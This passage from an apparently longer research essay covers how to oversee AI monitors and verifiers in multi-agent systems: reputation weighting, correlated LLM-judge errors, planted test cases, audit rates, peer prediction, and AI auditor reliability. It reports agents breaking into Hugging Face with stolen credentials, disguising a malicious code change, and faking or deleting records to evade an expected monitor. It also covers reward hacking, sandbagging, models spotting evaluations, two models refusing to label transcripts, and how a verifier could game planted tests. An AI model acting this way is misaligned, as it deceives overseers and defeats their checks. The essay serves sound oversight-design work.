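| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 80 | 100 |

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that how authority is organised matters more than which model is used, except for models that are corrupt nearly every time. Their figures only partly support this. For GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, the average rate varies by 36 percentage points between the three structures and by 26 between the two models. When the two smallest Qwen models are included, it varies by 21 points between structures and 57 between models. The structures also affect the models differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst under the federal structure, and GPT-5 mini under the communist one.

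They also suggest that greater model capability can outweigh the effect of good organisation, because corruption mostly rose with size among the Qwen models. But GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are much stronger than any of the Qwen models and had lower average corruption rates, so capability alone can't explain the results.

The percentages imply only about ten runs for each combination, so the 95% confidence interval is 26–88% for Claude's 60% and 0–31% for its 0%. The rates may also be inflated, because a single marked segment makes a whole run count as corrupt. The judge read 28,112 segments, or about 156 per run if they came from the roughly 180 runs in the table. If it wrongly marked one segment in 200, more than half of the clean runs would count as corrupt. S P and Kumaraguru checked the judge against human readers on 200 segments and found substantial agreement, but that sample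 is too small to rule out such an error rate. Claude's 0% under the socialist structure is some evidence that false alarms were rare.

The political labels probably don't explain the corruption. GPT-5 mini behaved similarly when the researchers removed the labels, and again when they moved the experiment to a simulated stock market. They did not repeat these checks with other models. Simple safeguards reduced corruption in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe cases.

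All of this evidence comes from simulation, and it bears only indirectly on capture, where agents with oversight duties come to serve those they are supposed to oversee. A run counts as corrupt if any agent abused its authority, so the rates don't show how often capture occurred.

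## When does weighting leave the judgement to a few agents?

Weighting can leave the judgement to a few agents even if every agent is honest and nobody is attacking the system. This can happen through the number of cases each monitor gets and the way the system decides who was right.

Suppose a system assigns cases in proportion to weight, and two monitors are each right 90% of the time. One has judged 70 cases and the other 20. With Beta scores and log-odds weights, the first has a weight of 2.08 and the second 1.85, so the first keeps getting more cases although it is no more skilled. This gap is small and shrinks as both records grow.

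The way a system decides who was right can do more damage. Many systems credit a monitor when it agrees with the final decision, and trusted monitors have the most influence on that decision. For example, three established monitors might each have 19 right verdicts and one wrong, while seven newer monitors each have three right and one wrong. Each established monitor has a weight of 2.30, and each newer one has 0.69. Each established monitor therefore holds about 0.20 of the total weight, and the seven newer ones together hold about 0.40.

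Now a new kind of violation appears that the seven recognise and the three do not. The three win the first such case by 6.9 to 4.9, and the system records the seven as wrong. The seven's weights fall to 0.29 each after this case and to zero after a second, so the three now decide every case alone, even though the seven were right both times and nobody lied.

### The assumption of an honest weighted majority

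Johnson relies on the same feedback loop to make the knowledge-base protocol safe, and assumes that honest agents hold more than half of the total voting weight. Decisions then usually match honest votes, so the Beta scores of honest agents rise and those of other agents fall. Honest agents also rate each other well, which raises their EigenTrust values. Honest votes therefore gain weight, which improves decisions and further rewards honest agents.

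Johnson calls this argument circular, because it assumes an honest weighted majority in order to conclude that one forms. At most, the argument shows that such a majority tends to last once it exists. A dishonest minority that starts with a large enough advantage in reputation could stop an honest majority from forming.

Honest agents can also be wrong. Johnson defines honest agents as those that vote according to their genuine assessment. All ten monitors in the example are honest by that definition, so the assumption holds completely, yet the monitors that were right lost their influence. The argument holds only if the weighted majority is usually right on each kind of case that matters.

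In Johnson's simulation, the loop worked in the intended direction even when only 25% of the agents were honest, probably because the other 75% erred in different ways and their errors partly cancelled out. If the agents shared a blind spot, the resulting errors would not cancel out.

The protocol lets agents correct mistakes through disputes. If a dispute overturns an accepted item, everyone who approved it takes a large reputation penalty. But only agents in the highest tier may file disputes, and the earlier decisions favoured those agents.

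### Measuring concentration

A common measure of concentration is the effective number of monitors,

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where the weights $w_i$ are shares that add up to 1. Ten monitors with equal weights give $N = 10$, and a single monitor with all the weight gives $N = 1$. Three monitors at 0.20 and seven sharing 0.40 give $N = 7$, which sounds like a healthy spread. But the three hold 0.60 of the weight and outvote the other seven whenever they agree.

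A designer should therefore also report the smallest deciding group, which is the fewest monitors whose combined weight can settle a case. The designer can find it by adding up the weights from the largest down until they pass the threshold. Here it is three. After the first disputed case in the example, the effective number is still 4.8, but two monitors hold 52% of the weight and can decide a case by themselves.

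Whether a few agents control the judgement depends on the voting rule. If a conviction needs two-thirds of the weight, it takes five of the ten monitors to convict, but any two of the established three can block a conviction. A description of such a system should give both the number of monitors needed to convict and the number needed to block, because a group that can only block may still protect its allies.

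Johnson measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have the same reputation and close to 1 when one agent has nearly all of it. The ten monitors would score 0.30. In the simulation, removing a limit on farming reputation raised the coefficient from 0.105 to 0.124 in the moderate scenario and from 0.120 to 0.143 in the harsh one. The share of accepted items that were good also rose, by 1.2 and 0.8 percentage points, so decisions improved slightly as reputation became more concentrated. But the coefficients cover all 100 agents, and only five reviewed each item, so they don't show how often one or two reviewers settled the result.

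### Golub and Jackson's condition

How much influence can one agent have before it spoils the judgement of a large group? Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, answer this for agents that estimate an unknown quantity. Each agent starts with its own estimate $x_i$, which is the truth plus independent random noise. It then repeatedly replaces its estimate with a weighted average of its neighbours' estimates. If the group settles on a single estimate, that estimate is

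$$\hat\mu = \sum_i s_i x_i$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s influence and the influences add up to 1. Golub and Jackson prove that the estimates in a growing group converge to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent tends to zero.

If each starting estimate has variance $\sigma^2$, the final estimate has variance $\sigma^2\sum_i s_i^2$, or $\sigma^2$ divided by the effective number. An agent that keeps 10% of the influence adds $0.01\sigma^2$ to this variance however many agents there are, so the effective number can never exceed 100.

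Influence here works like trust in EigenTrust. If agents averaged their opinions by EigenTrust's rule, with 20% of the trust reserved for four pre-trusted peers, each of those peers would keep at least 5% of the influence however large the network grew. Using pre-trusted peers to protect against Sybil attacks therefore breaks Golub and Jackson's condition.

Golub and Jackson find that prominent groups, which receive a disproportionate share of attention, are one obstacle to learning the truth. They also find that whether agents reach the truth is unrelated to how quickly they agree, so fast agreement among monitors is not evidence that they are right.

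The condition applies to a group that grows without limit, so it can't be used to determine how much influence is too much among ten monitors. It also assumes that every agent starts with some information. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) shows that when many agents start with none, a network that would otherwise use all the information may reflect only a fraction of it. Uninformed agents in effect pass their weight to the nearest informed agent. In a swarm like DeepMind's, where 62 of 100 agents noticed nothing, a few well-placed agents could gain a lot of influence this way.

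Social influence can also help. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* reports two experiments in which, under the right conditions, it made both individuals and the whole group more accurate.

### Delegated votes

Weight can also concentrate in a few agents when others choose to defer to them. In delegated voting, or liquid democracy, each voter either votes or hands its vote to someone else, who may pass it on. This is meant to move votes to better-informed voters.

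Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia studied rules by which voters choose delegates using only information about their neighbours. According to the summary in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026), they proved that if the network can take any shape, no such rule can always be at least as accurate as direct voting and sometimes more accurate.

Suppose 100 monitors are each right 60% of the time and one is right 80% of the time. If they make independent errors and all vote, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the 100 all delegate to the best monitor, the group is right only 80% of the time. The group does worse, even though each delegated to a more accurate monitor, because it no longer averages out individual errors.

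This result depends on the network and on how voters delegate. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) models delegation differently and describes three mechanisms that, in large groups, avoid harm and sometimes improve on direct voting. *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) objects to a related critique, arguing that people delegate mainly to those they trust, not to those they know to be competent. That may be true of people, but it should not reassure a designer of monitoring systems much, because a monitor may have earned trust by agreeing with others.

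Gilbert and colleagues add the problem of a shared source of information that arrives after the votes have been delegated. For example, a shared activity log might be accurate half the time and misleading the other half. Some monitors rely on the log and are right 95% of the time when it is accurate and 35% when it is misleading, or 65% on average. The others inspect the files themselves and are right 60% of the time either way. If everyone delegates to the monitors with the better average, a large group will almost always be wrong whenever the log is misleading.

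One safer rule that Gilbert and colleagues propose is to delegate only to agents that are better in every situation. Under this rule, no monitor in the example would delegate to the log readers. The drawback is that agents may delegate few votes at all. Gilbert and colleagues' results are proofs, which assume that voters already know who is better in each situation.

### Errors that models share

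A group can also have too few independent judgements even when its weights are equal. If $n$ monitors have equal weights and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, together they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent monitors. Ten monitors with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.6, and no number of extra monitors can take the figure above $1/0.6$, or 1.7. For the ten monitors with unequal weights, the same correlation gives 1.5. Equalising the weights would therefore gain almost nothing, because the shared errors have already removed most of the independent information.

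Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on the Helm questions, compared with 13% and 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of CVs with job descriptions, and found correlated errors there too.

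Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models that had neither in common. Using models from several companies is therefore only a partial remedy.

Shared errors also distort reputations. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated weaker models because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models because it couldn't give credit for correct answers to questions it got wrong itself. A monitor better than its verifier would lose reputation in the same way.

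Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score called CAPA,

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, taking into account the probability each gives to every answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means the two models agree no more often than they would by chance.

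Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade free-text answers from 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because better models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. If verdicts like these affected reputations, agents that resemble the judge would gain weight.

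Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, but the study doesn't establish the cause of this correlation.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for such judges, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models counted as about 3.5 independent judges on a larger set of pairs.

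In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges when they judged whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Weighting cannot recover information that none of the votes contains. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

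The correlation depends on the task, so a designer has to measure shared errors on the system's own cases. In Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between a Claude and a Gemini model across 62 tasks.

An average correlation can also hide the worst failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) finds that 15 leading models were all wrong on 3.3% of questions in one test, about 30 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicts from their average correlation. Hossain and colleagues created a test in which one vulnerable group of judges failed together. The correlation among all the judges' votes fell, so the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the verdicts became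 less accurate.

### When should a few agents decide?

The argument for concentrating weight in a few monitors is that they are better than the others, whose reports would only dilute their judgement. This holds if the evidence of their greater skill comes from cases with known answers and not from agreement among monitors, if that skill applies to the kind of case at hand, and if the other monitors would add little because they are few or make the same errors.

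Shared errors can reverse the result of the delegation example. Suppose the monitors are each right 60% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. Under a common statistical model of shared error (the beta-binomial), a majority vote is then right at most about 67% of the time, however many monitors vote. Deferring to the monitor that is right 80% of the time would be better.

Kohli's results support this. The best single judge roughly matched the panel of nine on one dataset (71.8% against 72.0%) and beat it on the other three by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. But finding the best judge required knowing the correct answers, and the best judge varied between datasets, with Qwen3-32B best on one and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. A reputation earned by agreeing with the majority is a much poorer guide to accuracy, and the single reputable agent in Johnson's simulation did worse than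 an equal vote.

Hossain and colleagues show how much the kind of case matters by testing the same judges on RewardBench and on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of responses. The mixed panel contains the three leading models, three Gemini models and the five open ones. All figures except the effective numbers are percentages.

| Judges | Dataset | Average accuracy of one judge | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
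|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | RewardBench | 66 | 2.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 92 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| Mixed panel of 11 | RewardBench | 78 | 3.8 | 91.5 |
| Five open models | PKU-SafeRLHF | 65 | 2.3 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 71 | 1.4 | 68.0 |
| Mixed panel of 11 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67 | 3.1 | 71.3 |

On RewardBench, the three leading models were so much more accurate that their majority beat the open models' majority by 23 points, despite their shared errors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they lost most of their individual advantage, and their majority did no better than the open models'. The mixed panel came within a few points of the best result on RewardBench and had the best result on PKU-SafeRLHF, but there were so few pairs that its differences from the leading three could be due to chance. A designer who doesn't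 know which kind of case will come next loses little accuracy by keeping the weaker judges.

Whether weighting helps also depends on the number of votes. When Johnson replayed ratings from Community Notes, reputation weights raised agreement with the platform's decisions from 98.0% to 99.5% on notes with 5 to 15 ratings, but lowered it from 98.2% to 95.0% on notes with more than 200. One careless rater can change the result when there are only a few votes, so it helps to favour reliable raters. With hundreds of votes from people who mostly judge separately, random errors have largely cancelled out already, and weighting discards useful votes.

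## Who checks the verifiers?

Weights, penalties and reputations all depend on a verifier's verdicts. In EscRepVote, the verifier is a very small model that nobody audits. A designer could appoint a second verifier to check the first, but the second might also be unreliable or compromised, and would then need a third to check it.

### Planting violations for the monitor to find

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, ends this regress without adding another layer of supervisors. Rahman's 2010 draft uses a restaurant as an example. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to compare the till with the night's bills and report any mismatch. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, Bob can report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he says, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

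Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports no mismatch. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage. Nobody needs to check Bob's answer, because Ann already knows what it should be.

In the formal version, looking takes the monitor one unit of effort, and the owner secretly arranges a violation with probability $1-\mu$. The monitor earns $1/\mu$ for correctly reporting no violation and $1/(1-\mu)$ for correctly reporting a violation. If the owner plants violations in 5% of cases, these payments are about 1.05 and 20. A monitor that never looks and always gives the same answer earns 1 on average, whichever answer it picks. A monitor that looks earns 2 on average, or 1 after subtracting its effort, so it does equally well, and slightly higher payments would make looking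 the better choice. Planting fewer violations is less work for the owner but raises the payment for finding one, which reaches 100 if the owner plants them in 1% of cases.

A monitor might still deviate in a way that no planted case could expose. Rahman argues that such a deviation is harmless, because if it is statistically indistinguishable from proper monitoring whatever the workers do, the monitor must detect their violations just as well.

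Similar tests are common. According to Rahman, airport security staff see images of bombs superimposed on their screens, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see who would hand them in. Customers of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, include images whose quality they already know among the tasks.

Rahman points out that the worker could defeat the contract by telling the monitor about the secret instruction, since neither would then need to make an effort. An operator who asks one agent to commit a planted violation therefore has to keep that agent from messaging the verifier. The contract also assumes that the owner knows about every violation. If a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage for reporting the truth. In a system with real violations, the operator should reward or penalise a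 verifier only on cases where it knows the answer.

Truebit, a 2017 design for outsourcing computations that are too expensive to run on a blockchain, uses a similar idea called forced errors. One party posts the result of a computation, and anyone may recompute it and challenge a mistake. But if results are nearly always right, challengers earn nothing and stop checking, which makes cheating safe. The protocol therefore requires the party to post a wrong result at random times and pays a jackpot to whoever catches it. To settle a dispute without a trusted judge, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, and the blockchain runs that step. Peer monitoring can settle disputes this way only when a program can reproduce the violation.

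### How often must an auditor look?

An audit here means that someone with a reliable way of finding the answer rechecks a verdict. Suppose a corrupt verdict would bring the verifier a gain $g$. The auditor rechecks each verdict with probability $q$ and recognises a corrupt one with probability $d$. If caught, the verifier forfeits the gain and pays a penalty $L$. Its expected profit from corruption is

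$$(1-qd)\,g - qd\,L$$

which is negative only if

$$q > \frac{g}{d\,(g+L)}$$

For a gain of 10, a penalty of 90 and a detection chance of 0.8, the auditor must recheck more than 12.5% of verdicts. The rate rises quickly with the gain:

| Gain from one corrupt verdict | Audit rate needed, with $L=90$ and $d=0.8$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 65.8% |
| 360 | 100% |
| More than 360 | No rate is high enough |

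A uniform audit rate therefore checks minor verdicts too often and important ones too rarely. If the auditor can estimate how much a verdict is worth to the parties, it should audit the more valuable verdicts more often.

The last row of the table shows why losing a reputation is a weak deterrent. The trusted role in the earlier example brings in $10 a month, and its owner expects to keep it for a year, so losing it costs $120. With a detection chance of 0.8, even auditing every verdict can't deter a bribe above $480. For larger bribes, the rest of the penalty would have to come from a deposit or some liability outside the system.

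Losing the role is a more effective penalty for a verifier that takes many small bribes. At an audit rate of 12.5%, each corrupt verdict has a 10% chance of being exposed, so the verifier has a 65% chance of being caught by its tenth corrupt verdict.

Honest verifiers also pay for this deterrence, since auditors can't always tell a mistake from a bribe. An honest verifier that errs in 2% of cases will pay the penalty of 90 about once in 500 verdicts, an average cost of 0.18 per verdict. A penalty of 990 would let the auditor cut the audit rate to 1.25%. The honest verifier's average cost would barely change, at 0.20 per verdict, but it would come as a ruinous loss once in 5,000 verdicts.

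The calculation also assumes that the verifier responds to penalties. An AI agent's deposit belongs to its owner, so the agent may not take losing it into account. Penalties also don't deter a verifier that a clever report has fooled. Audits help with these failures only by finding them.

### How many planted cases are enough?

Suppose a verifier wrongly clears one violation in 20. If the operator gives it $n$ planted violations, the chance that it clears at least one is $1-0.95^n$. This passes 95% when

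$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

so the operator needs 59 planted violations. For a verifier that wrongly clears one in 100, it needs 299. Planted cases in which the agent is innocent don't count towards these totals, though the operator needs those as well to find out how often the verifier convicts wrongly.

If a verifier judges 20 cases a day and one in 20 is a planted violation, it takes about two months to reach 59 planted violations. A corrupt verifier can do a lot of damage in that time. The operator could plant cases more often, but each one takes time the verifier could have spent on a real report.

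One missed violation isn't enough to justify removing a verifier. Even a good verifier that misses 1% of violations has a 45% chance of missing at least one out of 59. The operator should test further after a single miss, and set in advance how many misses will lead to removal.

These figures assume that the verifier errs as often on planted cases as on real ones. A captured verifier may judge everyone fairly except its allies. If none of the 59 planted cases names an ally, the verifier can judge them all correctly and still clear every violation its allies commit. Planted cases therefore need to cover the agents and kinds of violation that someone might want to protect.

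### Paying only for proven violations

*Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme that rewards monitors for finding real violations and uses no planted cases. In its example, agents post content on a website whose rules ban some of it. Submitting a post uses up one token, and tokens have no other use. An agent that runs low on tokens volunteers to check other agents' posts before they appear, and the system picks one volunteer at random for each post.

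A monitor that finds a bad post earns $1/b$ tokens, where $b$ is the share of posts that are bad. If 20% are bad, finding one earns five tokens, so a monitor earns one token per check on average. It earns nothing for approving a post. A false accusation also earns nothing, because the monitor must supply evidence that anyone can check almost instantly. Alechina and colleagues therefore see no need for anyone to monitor the monitors. A randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the reward, which keeps the total number of tokens constant. New agents start with none, so an agent can't escape its share of the monitoring by leaving and rejoining under a new name.

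Alechina and colleagues prove that if agents break the rules only by accident, large systems of patient agents have an approximate equilibrium in which monitors check every post and no bad post gets through. If agents break the rules deliberately, perfect enforcement cannot be an equilibrium. Nobody would attempt a violation that was certain to be caught, so monitors would earn nothing and stop looking, and violations would become profitable again. Bob has the same problem in a restaurant where nobody ever takes money from the till. Rahman's owner solves it by planting violations, and Alechina and colleagues by tolerating a few real ones.

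The designer chooses a tolerable share of bad submissions, $\beta^*$. If a bad post is worth $\kappa$ times as much to its author as a good one, and monitors check a share $1-1/\kappa$ of posts, authors do equally well with either. The system then adjusts the checks to keep the observed share of bad submissions, $\beta$, near the target:

$$P(\text{check}) = 1-\frac{\beta^*}{\beta\kappa}$$

With $\kappa=2$ and a target of 1%, monitors check half the posts. If the share of bad submissions rises to 2%, they check 75%. Lowering the target makes a monitor's income less regular. At 1%, a monitor earns 100 tokens for each bad post it finds, but has to check 100 posts on average to find one.

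A monitor can also approve an ally's bad post. If 100 of a system's 1,000 agents formed a coalition, the monitor picked to check a given post would have about a 10% chance of belonging to it. If three monitors had to approve each post independently, the chance that all three belonged to the coalition would fall to about 0.1%. This protection depends on random assignment and would be weaker if monitors outside the coalition tended to miss the same problems.

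The guarantees depend on the demanding assumptions that a check always finds any violation (or does so with a known probability) and that the evidence is indisputable. The fake proofs in the DeepMind swarm would meet the second condition, but a deleted test might not if the agent claimed to have had permission. In the study's simulations, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the predicted one with as few as 1,000 agents, but every agent had to follow the recommended strategy, so the simulations don't test whether language models would.

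### Peer prediction

If no evidence can settle a case, the system can still reward a monitor for how well its report predicts another monitor's report. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed this method, called *peer prediction*, in 2005.

Suppose one inspected agent in five is guilty. A monitor sees something suspicious in 80% of guilty agents and 10% of innocent ones. A monitor that has seen something suspicious should then expect a second monitor to see it too with probability 0.57, and one that has seen nothing should expect this with probability 0.14. The system turns the first monitor's report into the matching forecast $f$ and pays

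$$1-(o-f)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 if the second monitor reports something suspicious and 0 if it doesn't. If the second monitor is honest, a monitor that has seen something suspicious earns 0.75 on average for saying so and 0.57 for hiding it. A monitor that has seen nothing earns 0.88 for saying so and 0.70 for inventing a suspicion. Honesty therefore pays in both cases, although nobody knows whether the agent was guilty.

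But a monitor earns more by being honest only if the other monitor is honest too. If both always report nothing, they each earn 0.98, while two honest monitors average 0.85. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed fixing this by subtracting from their reward the rate at which two monitors agree on unrelated cases. Monitors that always give the same answer then earn nothing.

The reward for effort is also small. A monitor that doesn't look and always reports finding nothing earns 0.81 against an honest partner, so looking adds only 0.04 per case. The operator would have to scale up the rewards until they outweighed the effort of looking. Monitors built on the same model cause a harder problem. Their shared mistakes help them predict each other, so peer prediction would reward them for those mistakes.

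Alechina and colleagues report combining tokens with peer prediction in a separate paper, for communities where people can legitimately disagree about borderline cases. In that setting, a violation is whatever most of the community would find unacceptable, so the mechanism can't protect a minority that is right.

A system can also ask agents to rate themselves. *Perceptions and Truth* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) studies users who rate each other when only the rated user knows its true quality. It shows that if users rate themselves as well as others, even a simple scheme of punishments and rewards can make it worthwhile for them to take part and can improve the system's estimates. Those users want a good reputation or accurate information about others, whereas an agent that expects removal if it tells the truth has much less reason to cooperate.

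### Slashdot and the SWARM simulations

The technology news site Slashdot ran one of the best-known systems for checking moderators. The site gave some regular readers a few points for raising or lowering the scores of comments. Other readers then judged whether a sample of these ratings was fair, a step the site called metamoderation. Moderators whose ratings seemed unfair lost standing and became less likely to moderate again.

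Lampe and Resnick's *Slash(dot) and Burn* (2004) found that readers generally considered Slashdot's ratings fair, but that only about half of the ratings they judged unfair were later offset by a rating in the opposite direction. The review changed who would moderate in future and left other moderators to correct the score. A monitoring system that copied this would need a separate step to reopen bad verdicts. Slashdot's reviewers also judged each other by the community's own standards, so their approval is not independent evidence that the ratings were right.

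*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tested whether more frequent random audits improve behaviour in SWARM, a simulation of agents trading with each other. The audits covered ordinary dealings, not verifiers' verdicts. Raising the chance of an audit from 0 to 50% barely changed toxicity, the average probability that an accepted dealing is harmful, which went from 0.299 to 0.300. Total welfare fell from 112 to 107.

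Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that low audit rates may already deter as much as audits can, or that the penalties were too small. The first explanation doesn't fit their figures, because toxicity was just as low with no audits. Their list of limitations includes a third explanation, which is that the agents mostly followed fixed rules, and penalties counted against them without changing what they did. Audits can't deter agents that can't respond to them, so these results are almost no evidence about whether audits would deter language models.

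### How reliable are AI auditors?

When the records of agents' work are long and numerous, people can't recheck them all, so the auditor will often be another model. The largest public example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and only six days on OpenAI's premises. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

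These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while making a figure, and another described differences between two datasets that didn't exist. They also tended to adopt the perspective of the agent they were reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the behaviour, it moved the account further from the truth by suggesting that the first summary might have been too harsh, since other agents had approved the change.

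About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly auditing copies of itself. METR found no specific case of an analysis agent lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. It expects a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but says the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI help.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured the error rates of five AI auditors, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. The auditors reviewed transcripts that people had already labelled, from METR's MALT dataset of agents working on benchmark tasks. When set to flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all reward hacking, or cheating on a task to get a better score, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. Most of the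 sandbagging examples came from models that had been told to sabotage their work, so natural cases may be harder or easier to spot. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts.

A 5% false-alarm rate is a serious problem when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a violation. An auditor that catches 80% of them will flag 80 transcripts with violations and 495 without, so only 14% of its flags are correct. That auditor can choose which transcripts a person reads next, but it shouldn't decide which agents lose their roles.

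Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are unsuitable where almost every violation must be caught, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate corrects the share of flagged transcripts for the auditor's known error rates. In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of transcripts, and the correction gives

$$\frac{0.0575-0.05}{0.80-0.05} = 0.01$$

which is the true rate. But someone who believed that the false-alarm rate was 4% would estimate 2.3%, more than twice the truth. For rare violations, the estimate is only as good as the test that measured the auditor's false alarms, and that test needs human labels from the same system.

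### Can a verifier recognise a planted case?

A verifier that knows which cases are planted can judge those honestly and take bribes on the rest. Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones far better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Today's models are much stronger. However, the study asked models to classify transcripts rather than judge accusations in a live system, where a planted case only has to look like the others in the queue.

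According to METR, the agents in the Hugging Face attack had read the paper describing their benchmark and expected a model to read their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, but many of the agents worked on faking or deleting their records to get past the one they expected. At least 96 transcripts contained faked results, all apparently small tests. An auditor that relies on an agent's own records can't assume that they are intact.

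An operator needs many more planted cases if the verifier can recognise some of them as tests. If a verifier wrongly clears one violation in 20, the operator needs 59 planted cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If that verifier recognises 80% of planted cases and judges those correctly, its error rate on planted cases falls to one in 100, and the operator needs 299. If it recognises and correctly judges every planted case, the operator won't see an error however many cases it plants.

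A verifier that mistakes a real case for a test also has reason to judge it honestly. Rahman makes a similar point about police corruption rings, where the existence of informants could deter officers who didn't know whom to trust. The operator can make tests harder to recognise by reusing old cases that people have already settled, with the names and dates changed.

A safer method is to select real verdicts at random after the verifier has given them. The verifier can't recognise these audits in advance because nobody has chosen the cases yet. But an auditor then has to establish the right answer for each case, and few of the selected cases will be violations if violations are rare. If one case in 100 is a violation, the auditor would have to recheck about 5,900 cases to include 59 violations. Measuring how often a verifier misses violations therefore takes less work with planted cases,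 while later audits can show whether it behaves differently on real ones.

### What human review and appeals add

An appeal lets somebody who knows the case request a second check. Suppose a verifier convicts 100 agents, ten of them innocent. If all ten appeal, along with 30 of the guilty, a reviewer who hears the 40 appeals will see every wrongful conviction, while a random audit of 40 convictions would include only about four of the wrongful ones.

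Appeals by the accused don't correct wrongful acquittals, because a guilty agent won't appeal its own acquittal. The monitor whose true report was rejected might appeal, so it needs that right too. If its appeal succeeds, the system should correct the verdict and restore the monitor's reputation. A small penalty for failed appeals would discourage agents from appealing every verdict, but it would also discourage honest monitors that have been overruled before.

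Appeals are a biased sample of the verifier's decisions, since only some agents know how to appeal or expect to gain from it. An operator still needs random audits to estimate the verifier's error rate. Appeals are also slow, while agents can act in seconds, so appeals work best where the first sanction is a temporary suspension.

A human reviewer is a separate check only if they see the original evidence, because a reviewer who reads just a model's summary can miss its mistakes. METR's investigators had the raw transcripts and tried to check their agents' work by hand, but the excerpts made little sense without the surrounding context, and the investigators often had to rely on the agents anyway. Reading a few randomly chosen cases in full is slower than skimming many summaries, but it gives the reviewer a chance to notice what a summary left out.

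## How can the influence of a small group be limited?

Audits and planted cases expose a corrupt verifier only after it has given some bad verdicts. A designer can also limit in advance how much any agent or group can decide, so that a corrupt verifier does less harm before anyone catches it.

### Caps on individual agents

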